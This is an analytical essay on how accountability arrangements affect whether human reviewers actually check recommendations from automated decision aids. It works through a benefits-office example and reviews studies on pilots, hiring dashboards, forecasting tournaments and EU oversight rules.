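Patil and colleagues think laboratory experiments may make process accountability look better than it would be at work. One reason is that in most experiments, the people who had to explain their process did not know what the questioner considered a good one, so they looked for the most widely defensible approach. This led them to think more systematically and even-handedly. The people who answered for outcomes often knew the standard, such as the predictions of a statistical model or the judgments of supposed experts.

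Workplaces usually have manuals, training and senior colleagues to explain how things are done. Patil and colleagues argue that employees in such workplaces may adopt the approved procedure because it is approved, even if it is inadequate.

The manual in the benefits office might require reviewers to consult the aid's recommendation before deciding. A reviewer who reads the recommendation, sees no reason to doubt it and accepts it has then followed the manual. She can justify her decision by saying "the system said so", which was a poor answer when nobody had defined a good one but is now close to the official answer. If the office also requires her to explain her reasoning in writing only when she overrules the aid, process accountability would reward her for accepting recommendations, including the wrong ones.

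The same supervisor asking the same question could encourage checking if the manual told reviewers to compare the aid's earnings figure with the latest payslip and record both. But if a software update fixed the earnings errors and introduced rent errors, reviewers following the manual would keep checking payslips instead of rent, and would still have good answers in every interview.

Such pressure can come from a reviewer's colleagues as well as from written procedures. *Do the Right Thing*, a paper on accountability among managers, describes "policy bolstering," in which people who must justify themselves favor the way of deciding that their own group prefers. In an advertising agency, for example, the research department is likely to prefer numbers and the creative department personal judgment. A reviewer who expects questions might likewise follow her colleagues' opinion of a new system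 instead of verifying its output, leaning towards the system if they are proud of it or overruling it too readily if they resent it.

Patil and colleagues also object that the experiments may have treated people who answered for their process with more respect than people who answered for outcomes. Those who answered for their process usually expected an interview about how they had reached their decisions, which can suggest that the researchers valued their thinking. Those who answered for outcomes sometimes had to explain only why they had succeeded or failed, and in other studies they met nobody at all. In De Langhe's experiments, only the students who answered for their process expected an interview. Some of the benefit of answering for process may therefore have come from feeling respected.

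Small changes in wording can change the message a supervisor sends when asking about reasoning. Patil and colleagues contrast asking people to "justify/defend your views" with asking them to "help us to understand why you see things as you do." They also cite research in which close monitoring that signaled distrust made people less creative and less willing to help beyond their formal duties. A benefits office that introduces interviews after a scandal, with a memo about careless staff, should not expect the same results as an experiment in which a friendly researcher asked students about their thinking.

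Managers seem to sense that a process is easier to fake than a result. Patil and colleagues describe a field study in which people who distrusted employees tended to prefer outcome accountability for them. Whom they distrusted depended partly on their politics. American liberals were more likely to want strict outcome accountability for private companies' hiring and promotion decisions, and conservatives for public school teachers. These preferences don't show which system works better, but the worry about faking deserves attention, because a reviewer can leave a convincing record of a check she barely carried out.

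### When a token check pays better

Suppose the supervisor's approval of a recorded check is worth one minute of work to the reviewer, so b = 1 in the earlier inequality. The other values stay the same, so a real check takes two minutes and reveals 90% of errors. The reviewer can also make a token check, in which she opens the file, glances at the first page, types "file reviewed" and closes it. This takes 0.3 minutes and reveals 10% of errors.

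| | No check | Real check | Token check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected work saved by catching errors | 0 | 1.62 | 0.18 |
| Credit for a recorded check | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Time spent | 0 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Net benefit to her, in minutes | 0 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Wrong decisions per 100 claims | 6 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

With the credit, she gains from making a real check but gains more from making a token one. If she makes token checks, the supervisor will see a record of 100 checks in 100 claims, but the office will make nearly as many wrong decisions as it did when nobody checked. The half-minute credit in the earlier example has the same problem, because a real check would leave her 0.12 minutes better off and a token check 0.38 minutes.

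A larger credit doesn't help if both kinds of check earn it. At b = 5 the real check is worth 4.62 minutes and the token check 4.88, so the gap is still 0.26 minutes. Better documents alone wouldn't be enough, because even a real check that revealed every error would be worth only 0.80 minutes. If the manual's approved procedure is just to consult the aid, the reviewer earns the whole credit by reading a recommendation she was going to read anyway. Accepting it is then worth a full minute, which is more than either kind of check.

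Fairly small changes to other values would make a real check a better choice for the reviewer than a token one. This happens if she loses more than about 35 minutes to an uncaught error instead of 30, if the aid is wrong on more than about 7% of claims instead of 6%, or if the office can shorten a real check by 16 seconds, perhaps by putting the latest payslip at the front of the file. With a more accurate aid, larger changes are needed. If the aid is wrong on only 3% of claims, she has to lose about 71 minutes to an uncaught error before a real check is better for her.

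The supervisor can also make a real check more worthwhile than a token one by telling them apart. This works if he always credits real checks and refuses credit for more than 26% of token checks. That may be fairly easy if he asks about something that appears only in the file. A checker who spent 18 seconds on the first page would struggle to answer "What date was on the employer's letter?", but would answer "Did you review the file?" the same way as someone who had done a real check.

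## When being told to answer for a decision changes checking

Suppose a benefits office emails its reviewers to say that from Monday a supervisor will interview them about some of their decisions. The email creates assigned accountability, which is what people have been told they must answer for. Felt accountability is how strongly a reviewer expects to have to explain herself. Both differ from checking, because a reviewer can fully expect an interview and still not open the file. Studies often don't distinguish the three. Researchers give an instruction, count errors and conclude that accountability worked or didn't.

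### From the email to the file

The email may not change how accountable a reviewer feels. She may skim it, or remember that the last such email led to no interviews. She may also have felt accountable already. If she always writes her reasons as if a claimant's lawyer will read them, her checking is probably already good and stays the same.

A reviewer who feels accountable may still not check, because she is sure the aid is right, doesn't know which document would show an error, or has no time to look. In the earlier inequality, q × d × L + b > c, her loss from an uncaught error, L, is multiplied by q, her estimate of how often the aid is wrong. If she thinks the aid never fails, q is zero, and a larger penalty for errors gives her no more reason to check. The credit for a recorded check, b, doesn't depend on q, so knowing she will be interviewed about her reasoning could still lead her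 to open the file, though perhaps only for a token check.

A weak effect at any one step greatly weakens the effect of the whole chain. Suppose the email raises the share of reviewers who feel accountable from 60% to 70%, and feeling accountable makes a reviewer 30 percentage points more likely to open a file. The email then raises the share who open a file by only three percentage points. If each participant in an experiment decided once whether to open a file, researchers would need more than 4,000 people in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference. In a smaller experiment, they would probably not detect the email's effect, even though feeling accountable had a large effect on checking.

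### Pilots who expected an interview

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka, Susan Heers and Mark Burdick tested assigned accountability on experienced airline pilots in a simulator study published in 1998. According to *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making* (Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu, 2012), the researchers told pilots in the accountable group that experimenters would monitor and evaluate their use of the automated systems and collect data on their performance. The pilots would then have to justify their performance and strategies in an interview, so they were accountable for both outcome and process.

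The researchers tried to make the other pilots feel unobserved. They told these pilots that the data-collection computer had broken down, so nobody would record their performance, and they didn't mention an interview. They switched off the monitors at the experimenters' station while these pilots were in the room, and left the video camera off and pointing away from them.

The two groups' performance did not differ significantly, whereas in the 2000 experiment students accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors. But in a questionnaire after the flight, some pilots reported feeling more accountable than others for their performance and for how they used the automation. These pilots were significantly more likely to double-check the automation against other cues, and they made fewer omission errors.

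The pilots may have differed from the students because they already felt accountable when they arrived. An airline pilot answers to a captain, an employer and a regulator, and may fly a simulator as if all three were watching. Telling pilots the computer was broken wouldn't remove that habit, and promising them an interview might add little to it. Some pilots may also have doubted the story about the computer. In either case, the two groups of pilots could have felt about equally accountable despite their different instructions, and the experiment would then not have compared different levels of accountability.

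The relationship between feeling accountable and double-checking is harder to interpret than the comparison between the groups, because the researchers randomly assigned who would expect an interview but not who would feel accountable. Checking could have produced the feeling, or some third trait could have produced both.

Reviewers who say they feel accountable could check many more claims than their colleagues even if the feeling had no effect on checking. Suppose an office has 20 careful reviewers, who check 90% of claims, and 20 careless ones, who check 30%. On a questionnaire, 16 of the careful reviewers and four of the careless ones say they feel accountable. Those 20 check an average of 78% of claims, and the other 20 check 42%. This 36-point gap arises only because the careful reviewers were more likely to say they feel accountable.

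Experience could play the same role among pilots. According to Mosier and colleagues, more experienced pilots in the 1998 study tended to show more automation bias. If newly trained pilots also feel more accountable, perhaps because instructors questioned them recently, feeling accountable and checking would be correlated without either causing the other. Another problem is that pilots answered the questionnaire after flying, and their memories of the flight were imperfect. Some remembered cues that they expected to see but that had not been there.

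Mosier and colleagues' 1996 abstract, which probably covers the same pilots, reports the result for felt accountability but not for the accountability instructions. Someone who read only the abstract could easily conclude that the instructions had worked.

The 2012 report concludes that professional pilots have to internalize accountability, and that imposing it is not enough. This is a reasonable guess, but the study can't confirm it, because the researchers did not succeed in getting anyone to internalize accountability. An airline that hired more conscientious pilots could see the same relationship between feeling accountable and checking. The report's recommendation that airlines train pilots in which indicators to check and where to find them is better supported, since even a pilot who feels fully accountable can't verify an alert without knowing which display would contradict it.

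Measuring how accountable pilots felt after the instruction but before the flight would have helped. If pilots who expected an interview already felt more accountable before takeoff and then checked more, the checking could not have caused the feeling. This would still require a good questionnaire, since expecting an interview changed what players did in the hospital game but not how prepared they felt to justify themselves.

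### A warning and a statement of responsibility

The hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues recorded checking in more detail. Participants chose and ranked five of ten applicants for a job as head of marketing, then did the same for a job running a psychosocial facility. They had up to ten minutes for each. The dashboard's opening page listed the applicants with the AI's assessments. Clicking on an applicant opened an overview of their background, which led to more detailed pages on education, abilities and personality, and then to a transcript of the applicant's chat with a chatbot.

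For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognize an academic title. Participants could find these errors only in the overviews and detailed pages, so anyone who decided from the opening page could not have verified the ratings. The software recorded the time participants spent, their clicks and the pages they visited.

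The experiment had a 3 × 2 design. All participants received a basic description of the dashboard, and one group received only that. A second group also read that an AI had processed the applications and that similar systems had made errors, so it was essential to check all the relevant information. Participants in the third group also read about Article 22 and were told that they had to verify the dashboard's assessment and were responsible for the decision. Half of each group saw one percentage score per applicant on the opening page, and half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

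The responsibility text also contained a form of process accountability. Participants read in its last sentence that after the task, "you will answer questions about the reasoning behind your selection decision." They therefore received more than a reminder of their duty, although the researchers never asked them to justify their choices.

The researchers analyzed 93 people after removing three with technical problems and four who finished both tasks unusually fast. Of the 93, 90% were full-time students, mostly of psychology. Removing the fastest participants is a common precaution, but it may have removed some of those who checked least. The next table shows the main averages.

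| | Basic description (28 people) | Warning about errors (33) | Statement of responsibility (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages visited, first job | 8.32 | 15.18 | 10.47 |
| Detailed pages visited, second job | 8.43 | 14.76 | 9.91 |
| Seconds on chat transcripts, second job | 15.22 | 32.22 | 17.77 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
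| Own rating of their decisions, 1 to 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

For the first job, people who read the warning visited significantly more of the detailed pages than people who read only the basic description. For the second job, they spent significantly longer on the chat transcripts, opened more of them and clicked more in them. The statement of responsibility made no significant difference to any measure of checking.

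The warning changed where people looked, but not always usefully. For the second job, the only significant increases were on the chat transcripts, where the planted errors weren't visible. For both jobs, people who read the warning also spent less time on the overviews than the control group did, though not significantly less. They did not choose more suitable applicants than anyone else, yet they rated their own decisions significantly higher. That rating was partly based on whether they thought they had considered all the information and checked the assessments, so it may reflect pride in their effort more than in their choices.

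Across all participants, those who visited more of the detailed pages chose more suitable applicants, with correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. These correlations have the same weakness as the pilots' questionnaire, because a careful person may both open more pages and judge applicants better.

The display made less difference than the instructions. For the first job, people who saw a single score spent 106 seconds on the opening page, and those who saw three ratings spent 181. For the second job, the times were 63 and 106 seconds. The researchers found no differences on the deeper pages or in the applicants chosen. A single score takes less time to read than three ratings, so less time on the opening page needn't mean less care.

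### Why the responsibility text may have failed

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people do better when they are responsible for the process than for the outcome. This doesn't fit their study very well, since the text participants read already made them responsible for the process by promising questions about their reasoning. Their other suggestion is more convincing. People in experiments expect researchers to evaluate them, so the control group may have felt responsible too. With ten applicants for each job, that group visited an average of 7.4 overviews for the first job and 8.3 for the second, so even people with no special instructions seem to have looked at most of the applicants.

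The promise of questions was also vague. The text left out who would ask them, whether a person would listen to the answers, and what would happen if the answers were poor. A psychology student at a university computer could easily take "you will answer questions" to mean another questionnaire, and every group had to fill in questionnaires afterwards. The pilots, by contrast, knew that the experimenters would interview them about their use of the automation.

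The statement of responsibility also explained in legal terms why participants had to check, but gave them no reason to think the dashboard was wrong. Both texts told people to verify, but only the warning mentioned errors, which probably raised their estimate of q. The warning also explained that the AI had extracted information from the applications and compared it with the job requirements, which could have given participants some idea of how it might go wrong. Skitka's crews likewise improved after learning about errors, but not reliably after being ordered to verify.

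The researchers tested whether the responsibility text had worked by asking participants how far they agreed that they had checked the dashboard's assessment because they felt responsible under the data protection law. Agreement averaged 3.50 out of 5 in the responsibility group and 2.64 in the control group, a significant difference. But the statement combines a feeling, a legal reason and an act. Someone who felt very responsible but hadn't checked, or who had checked out of curiosity, would have to disagree with it. The responsibility group had also just read that the law obliged them to check, so they knew which answer would look good.

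The experiment was too small to show that the responsibility text did nothing. For the first job, the text led people to visit an estimated 2.15 more detailed pages, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.90 fewer to 8.20 more. That interval includes the warning's estimated effect of 6.86 more pages, so the text may have had no effect or worked as well as the warning. The evidence that the text did less than the warning is a little stronger for time spent on the transcripts, where the upper end of the interval is 15 seconds and the warning added 17.

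The experiment also doesn't establish that the warning worked better than telling people they would have to explain themselves, even though one difference was significant and the other wasn't. Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, the gap between the two groups for the first job is 4.7 pages with a standard error of about 2.7, which chance could plausibly produce. The results give some reason to warn people about errors, but little reason to stop telling them that they will have to explain themselves.

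### An audience implied by the situation

Accountability can also change how much people use advice without any sign that they check it more. Aghazadeh and colleagues asked 410 online participants to imagine that they owned a house and to estimate its value. Some needed the value to decide whether to sell the house, which the researchers call an operating decision. Others had to report it on a business loan application, a reporting decision that a loan officer would presumably examine. This implied that the second group should aim for a defensible figure, though no real person would question them about it.

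Participants saw photos and details of a house, along with the prices of comparable houses, and made a first estimate of its price. They then received an estimate from either an algorithm or a human estate agent. Some also learned that 90% of this adviser's estimates were accurate. The researchers measured how much weight participants put on this advice, on a scale from 0 to 1.

When the researchers gave no accuracy rate, participants put an average weight of 0.53 on the algorithm's estimate if they were thinking of selling and 0.72 if they were applying for a loan. The advice was always 6% below the participant's own first estimate. A participant who first estimated $300,000 would have seen advice of $282,000, and these weights would lead to final estimates of about $290,500 for selling and $287,000 for the loan. Giving the accuracy rate raised the weight on the algorithm to 0.65 in the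 selling decision but barely changed it in the loan decision, where it was 0.70.

For the human agent, the accuracy rate raised the weight in the loan decision from 0.58 to 0.79. The researchers had predicted that the rate would raise the weight less for the algorithm than for the agent, especially in the loan decision. Their main test of this prediction was significant, but for the algorithm alone, the difference between the two decisions was only marginally significant (p = 0.06, one-tailed).

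A follow-up experiment may help explain why people favored the algorithm for the loan decision when there was no accuracy rate. In it, 101 people had to report a value on a loan application. Of those asked for an objective estimate, 54% chose the algorithm as their adviser, compared with 37% of those asked for an accurate one, though this difference too was only marginal. If a benefits reviewer also wants to look objective, the email about interviews could make her accept more recommendations.

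The researchers did not record whether anyone went back to the comparable sales, so the experiment can't show whether people gave weight to the advice because they had checked it or because they deferred to it. It also can't show whether following the advice was wise, because the advice depended on each person's first estimate. Someone whose estimate was 20% too high received advice that was still about 13% too high, and someone whose estimate was 10% too low received advice that was about 15% too low.

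The accountability manipulation was also mild. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their concern about justifying the advice to others at 3.82 in the loan decision and 3.44 in the selling decision. The two situations differed in other ways too. A seller setting a price and a borrower describing collateral have different reasons to want a high or low figure, which could explain some of the effect.

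Accountability may also change which advice people accept without changing how much they accept overall. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat build on their earlier survey experiment with Dutch participants, who were more inclined to adopt an algorithm's advice when it matched their stereotypes. In the new experiment, they make some participants, chosen at random, accountable before they decide, and predict that these participants will be less selective. The conference abstract gives no results. It doesn't specify whether participants must answer for their reasoning or for the outcome, and it describes no measure of checking.

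Overall acceptance rates can hide an effect of accountability on how reviewers treat different groups. Suppose reviewers accept 90% of recommended refusals for claimants from a group they distrust and 70% for everyone else, and each group makes up half of the claims. If accountability brought both figures to 80%, it would remove the difference in treatment. A researcher who looked only at overall acceptance would see 80% before and after, and report that accountability had no effect.

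The aid's design may also affect how responsible people feel. In the 2026 article *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with help from an AI and showed only some of them explanations of its recommendations. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer cases in which people dropped a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. But people who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and assigned it more of the responsibility, and both were associated with more such cases.

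If the same thing happens in the benefits office, the one-line explanation on the reviewer's screen could undo part of what the email achieved. But Matschak and colleagues varied the explanations and only measured responsibility, so the link between shifting responsibility and following wrong advice is a correlation, as it was with the pilots. They also counted changed answers, which don't show whether anyone checked. Dharanikota and Ilango's trial assigns responsibility directly, so it should give better evidence on that link.

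### When a null result counts

A null result counts against accountability itself only if the instruction made people feel accountable. Before their first decision, they need to know who will question them and about what, and believe that it will happen. The comparison group must not expect similar questioning. Researchers can test this by asking both groups, just before the task begins, how likely it is that someone will ask them to explain their decisions. The question shouldn't mention checking, or it will have the same problem as the question in the hiring experiment.

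People must also be able to check the aid, which means having independent information that could reveal its error, some idea of where to find that information and enough time to read it. Researchers have to record whether people opened the information, as well as count errors.

An experiment also has to be large enough to rule out an effect that would matter. In the hiring experiment, the number of detailed pages visited had a standard deviation of about ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of three pages, the experiment would have needed about 175 people in each group, more than five times as many as it had.

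Neither study with a null result met all of these conditions. The pilots had a clear audience and a clear question, but professional habit may have made both groups feel accountable. The hiring participants could easily get useful information, but the promise of questions was vague, the control group already looked at most of the applicants, and the groups were small.

If defenders of accountability could dismiss every null result by claiming that participants didn't feel accountable, no experiment could count against them. Researchers can prevent this by deciding beforehand how much the feeling has to rise for the instruction to count as successful. If it rises that much, the evidence is easy to reach and a large experiment still finds almost no extra checking, then that kind of accountability has failed in that task. A manager can also learn from an instruction that doesn't produce the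 feeling. If an email doesn't make reviewers feel accountable, the manager knows that the email is inadequate, even if a real interview might have worked.

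## Combining targets and making real checks count

An office that wants its reviewers to check the aid can hold them accountable for both how they reasoned and whether they were right, which researchers call hybrid accountability. The argument for combining the two is that each criterion covers something the other misses.

A supervisor who reads records can mistake a token check for a real one, but a reviewer who makes token checks signs far more wrong decisions, and the difference will show if head office traces enough of them. Questions about reasoning protect a careful reviewer who was unlucky, for example because a forged payslip deceived her. They also give her a reason to check even when errors are too rare for her to worry about appeals, because the supervisor may ask about any claim, including one the aid got right.

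Intelligence agencies show what can happen without that protection. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe agencies that must predict events that may be unpredictable and are blamed for both false alarms and missed threats. They argue that this alternating blame encourages symbolic gestures over real reform. The same could happen in a benefits office if a scandal about wrong refusals followed one about fraud. Its reviewers might lean towards whichever error was not being criticised that year.

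### What the penalty and the credit each do

Suppose head office traces three errors in ten and imposes a penalty equal to 60 minutes of work. The supervisor gives a credit worth one minute for any recorded check, real or token. The other values stay the same.

| | No check | Real check | Token check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected work and penalties avoided | 0 | 2.59 | 0.29 |
| Credit for a recorded check | 0 | 1 | 1 |
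| Time spent | 0 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Net benefit to her, in minutes | 0 | 1.59 | 0.99 |

With the credit alone, the token check was the better choice for her. Adding the penalty makes the real check the better choice, because it catches nine times as many errors. The credit doesn't affect the choice between them, since both kinds of check earn it.

With these numbers, head office doesn't need the supervisor, because the penalty alone makes a real check worth 0.59 minutes to her and a token check slightly less than nothing. The combination matters more when head office traces fewer errors. If it traces one in ten, the penalty alone leads her to check nothing and the credit alone leads her to make token checks. Together they make a real check worth 0.94 minutes and a token check 0.92. She would then make real checks, but the difference is less than two seconds, which is too small to rely on.

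The next table gives the share of errors that head office must trace before a real check becomes the checker's best choice. The last column is for the case where the supervisor can always tell a real check from a token one.

| Aid's error rate | Penalty only | Penalty, and credit for any recorded check | Penalty, and credit for real checks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 12% | 9% | No tracing needed |
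| 3% | 73% | 68% | 12% |
| 2% | Even certain tracing is not enough | Even certain tracing is not enough | 43% |

Crediting only real checks helps a great deal, especially with an accurate aid, while crediting any recorded check barely helps. A supervisor who wants better checking should therefore work on telling real checks from token ones before increasing the credit. All these values are invented, and real reviewers don't calculate to the second. The result also depends on removing the counter from the wall. If speed pressure makes each minute count double, a real check leaves the reviewer 0.41 minutes worse off and a token check leaves her 0.69 minutes better off.

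### A ten-month forecasting tournament

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared process, outcome and hybrid accountability in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services. The tournament involved no automated aid. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people estimated the probability of world events, such as a North Korean long-range missile test. They could answer up to 137 questions and revise each answer until the question closed.

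Everyone first took a 90-minute course on forecasting, which taught them, for example, to look up how often similar events had happened. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of the three kinds of accountability, and to work alone or in a team. They judged the outcome group only on accuracy. The process group received a monthly score out of 100, and the researchers promised that bad luck would not lower it. For the hybrid group, accuracy and process counted equally.

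Half of the process score was based on behaviors that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years of the tournament: revising forecasts, writing explanations, including links in them and clicking on news stories. Participants knew roughly how this half worked but not which behaviors counted. For the other half, about 11 forecasters from outside the experiment rated each written explanation on how useful it was and how well it applied what the course taught.

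The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. For a question with two possible answers, a forecaster who gave the right answer a probability of *p* scores 2(1 − *p*)², so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst score. The next table gives the scores for each group's averaged forecasts. The middle column converts each score into the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the right answer on every question to get that score. The last column shows how often outside forecasters changed their forecast after reading an explanation from the group.

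| Accountable for | Brier score | Equivalent probability for the right answer | Readers who changed their forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% | 10.6% |

The process group was significantly less accurate than either of the other groups, though the differences were small (0.23 and 0.15 standard deviations). Individuals in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but those in the outcome group were more accurate on later ones. Individuals in the hybrid group were about as accurate as those in the outcome group throughout.

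Explanations from the process and hybrid groups persuaded more readers. Readers who changed their forecasts became more accurate 85% of the time, and by about the same amount, whichever group had written the explanation. Process accountability therefore spread more useful information by making explanations more convincing, but it did not improve the advice in them.

Another group was not held accountable for anything and did much worse, scoring 0.411 against 0.282 for an outcome-accountable group recruited in the same way. Chang and colleagues caution that they did not assign people to this group at random. Its members also had no training and no feedback on how they were doing. The lack of feedback could have mattered a lot, but the lack of training probably mattered little, because outcome-accountable forecasters without training scored 0.269, about the same as those with it.

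In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the course's guidelines more often were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, had the worst scores. Perhaps good forecasters tend to follow the guidelines, but rewarding other people for following them does not make them good forecasters. Similarly, a manager who notices that the best reviewers open the most documents could wrongly conclude that rewarding reviewers for opening documents would make them better at reviewing.

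The tournament's accuracy results carry over poorly to checking an aid. Every question in the tournament eventually had a clear answer, and people in the outcome group received a score about three times a month. The equivalent in the benefits office would be head office tracing every error, which is the best possible situation for outcome accountability. The forecasters also had no recommendation they could accept without reading. They were predicting events that depend partly on chance, whereas an employer's letter can settle a benefits claim. Chang and colleagues suggest that process accountability may work best where standard practices are more closely tied to results. That describes comparing a payslip with the aid's earnings figure.

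The finding about the hybrid is more useful to the office. These forecasters worked under both targets for ten months, kept nearly all the accuracy of the outcome group and wrote explanations that others used, although some researchers had feared that two targets would overwhelm people. They were mostly highly educated volunteers, so benefits staff with a full queue might cope less well. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not improve performance on tasks that were politically charged or involved a lot of chance, and sometimes made it worse.

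### Control and innovation

Patil and colleagues describe the choice between process and outcome accountability as a trade-off between control and innovation. Managers want employees to use practices that work, because this makes decisions more consistent. Formal procedures also give managers some control over work that their employees usually understand better. But managers also want employees to notice when a practice has stopped working and find a better one. Process accountability favors control because it directs attention to the steps, while outcome accountability favors innovation because it directs attention to the goal.

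Either process or outcome accountability can go too far, as in the earlier example of the reviewer who noticed that most of the aid's errors involve recent job changes. When the office combines the two, she has a reason to look for the pattern, and her supervisor asks her about it. The office can then test her method on old claims and, if it works, add it to the manual.

Patil and colleagues warn that hybrids often go wrong. Research on teams has found that people with conflicting individual and collective goals tend to focus on one and neglect the other, and competing goals can delay decisions. In the benefits office, reviewers would probably focus on whichever target they heard about more often. If the supervisor comments every Friday but appeals take six months, the hybrid may in practice be process accountability.

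As a remedy, Patil and colleagues suggest giving employees a real say in how they work. A reviewer who departs from the manual needs to believe that her supervisor will listen to her reasons and might accept them. They expect the change to make people under process accountability pay more attention to results, and people under outcome accountability pay more attention to method. Their hypothesis is plausible but needs testing.

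### What to ask reviewers for

A reviewer should not be able to get credit for checking just by glancing at the first page. The office could ask her to record a piece of independent evidence, give reasons for accepting recommendations as well as overriding them, and review some claims with planted errors.

Recording the evidence is the simplest option. For each claim, she could enter one relevant fact from the file that the aid's screen doesn't show, such as the date of the latest payslip, and note whether it fits the recommendation. This mainly helps people who don't look properly, who made most of the errors in the life-support experiments. It does less for people who see the evidence and discount it. If each entry takes ten seconds, the entries for 80 claims take about 13 minutes a day. The risk of needless overrides is low because she only has to look. The greater risk is that she looks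 up only the date.

When an office requires a written reason only for overriding the aid, the extra effort can discourage corrections, as it did in the annotation experiment. Requiring a reason for accepting the advice too would remove this difference in effort. But a supervisor may learn little from the reasons, since fuller justifications did not mean more accurate judgments in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments.

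Written reasons also take time. At 30 seconds each, reasons for accepting 75 recommendations would take over 37 minutes a day, enough to check and close six more claims. The office could instead tell reviewers in advance that it will ask them to explain one in ten accepted recommendations, and choose which ones after they have signed. That would take about four minutes a day, and reviewers would still need to be ready to explain every decision. The form should be equally short for accepting and overriding, since making acceptance harder would encourage needless overrides.

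Planted errors test checking more directly. The office could attach wrong recommendations to old claims whose right answers it knows and mix these claims into the queue, with safeguards so that no decision on them reaches a claimant. It could also remove the flag from a claim with two different addresses to test for omission errors, which appeals rarely reveal.

Suppose each reviewer gets one planted error a day for 20 days. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors will miss about two, one who catches 60% will miss about eight, and one who makes token checks will miss about 18. If the supervisor talks to everyone who misses five or more, he will talk to about 95% of the reviewers who catch 60% and about 4% of those who catch 90%. A month of appeals would distinguish these two groups much less clearly.

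At six minutes a claim, the 20 planted claims take her two hours a month, plus the time someone needs to prepare them. A penalty for missing planted errors can also replace the outcome penalty when real errors never come back. If that penalty is equivalent to 60 minutes, the average value of a real check under process accountability rises from 0.62 minutes to about 1.3, while the value of a token check rises only from 0.88 to 0.96.

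Researchers already use planted errors to study checking, as Skitka did in the flight task and Kupfer and colleagues did with their hiring dashboard. Both used the errors to measure behavior, but neither compared people who had to answer for missing them with people who did not. The effect of planted errors on staff who know about them is therefore a guess. Staff could see the test as a trap, so managers should explain it openly. The errors also need to vary, or reviewers will learn to look only for the kind the office usually plants.

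Needless overrides are a serious risk here, because a reviewer who overrules every recommendation would pass a test made up only of wrong ones. The office should also plant correct recommendations in files that look suspicious, such as one with an odd but genuine payslip, and count how many she overturns. A person can often disagree with an aid and still be a poor check on it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites evidence that judges in several American jurisdictions often override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which has inflated detention rates.

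### What oversight rules ask for

Under *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a form that enables the people who oversee them to understand what the system can and can't do and to notice when it behaves unexpectedly. It must also enable them to remain aware that they may tend to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias.

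These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them. Under the new *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of how they are used, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into certain regulated products. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists access to essential services among the fields covered by the December 2027 date, so that date probably applies to an aid that recommends whether to pay benefits.

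Knowing about automation bias doesn't ensure that people check. Learning about these errors did not help Skitka's crews with omission errors, and a warning did not lead people in the hiring experiment to choose better applicants. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and examines how hard the awareness requirement is to enforce. In the benefits office, for example, the aid's supplier can add a warning to the screen but can't remove the counter on the wall.

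Green objects more fundamentally that such policies assume people can oversee algorithms, when most of the evidence suggests they can't. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful." He argues that an office can satisfy the first kind by having someone rubber-stamp the algorithm's decisions, that people tend to use their discretion badly, and that none of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely.

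His evidence includes errors in both directions. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges regularly departed from risk scores, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. He mentions an exception, a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

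The evidence about judges may not apply to a benefits office, because a reviewer there may have a letter that settles the claim, while no document can show a judge whether a defendant will commit a crime next year. But having such evidence is not enough if people don't look at it or don't believe it. Police can check a face match by comparing the two faces, yet Green describes a man whom Detroit police arrested because of a match that was clearly wrong.

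Green wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit the evidence for public review and approval. An agency could produce this evidence by planting errors for reviewers to find. If the office's reviewers catch only three of 20, the office can't honestly claim that their signatures protect claimants.

He also warns that oversight policies let agencies and vendors shift responsibility for a bad algorithm onto junior staff. Hybrid accountability could make this worse, because it penalizes the reviewer for an uncaught error but not the manager who bought the aid. The office could reduce that risk by holding managers accountable for the aid's own error rate, which it can estimate from a sample of thoroughly checked claims.

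### Making checks visible to colleagues

Reviewers may also be influenced by what they see each other do. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) explored this with a computer simulation, so its results are not data about people. In each run, 400 simulated users faced 100 tasks in turn. Each user solved the task alone, accepted the AI's answer or verified it, and then updated an estimate of how good the AI was. Users could also see what their neighbors in a network had done.

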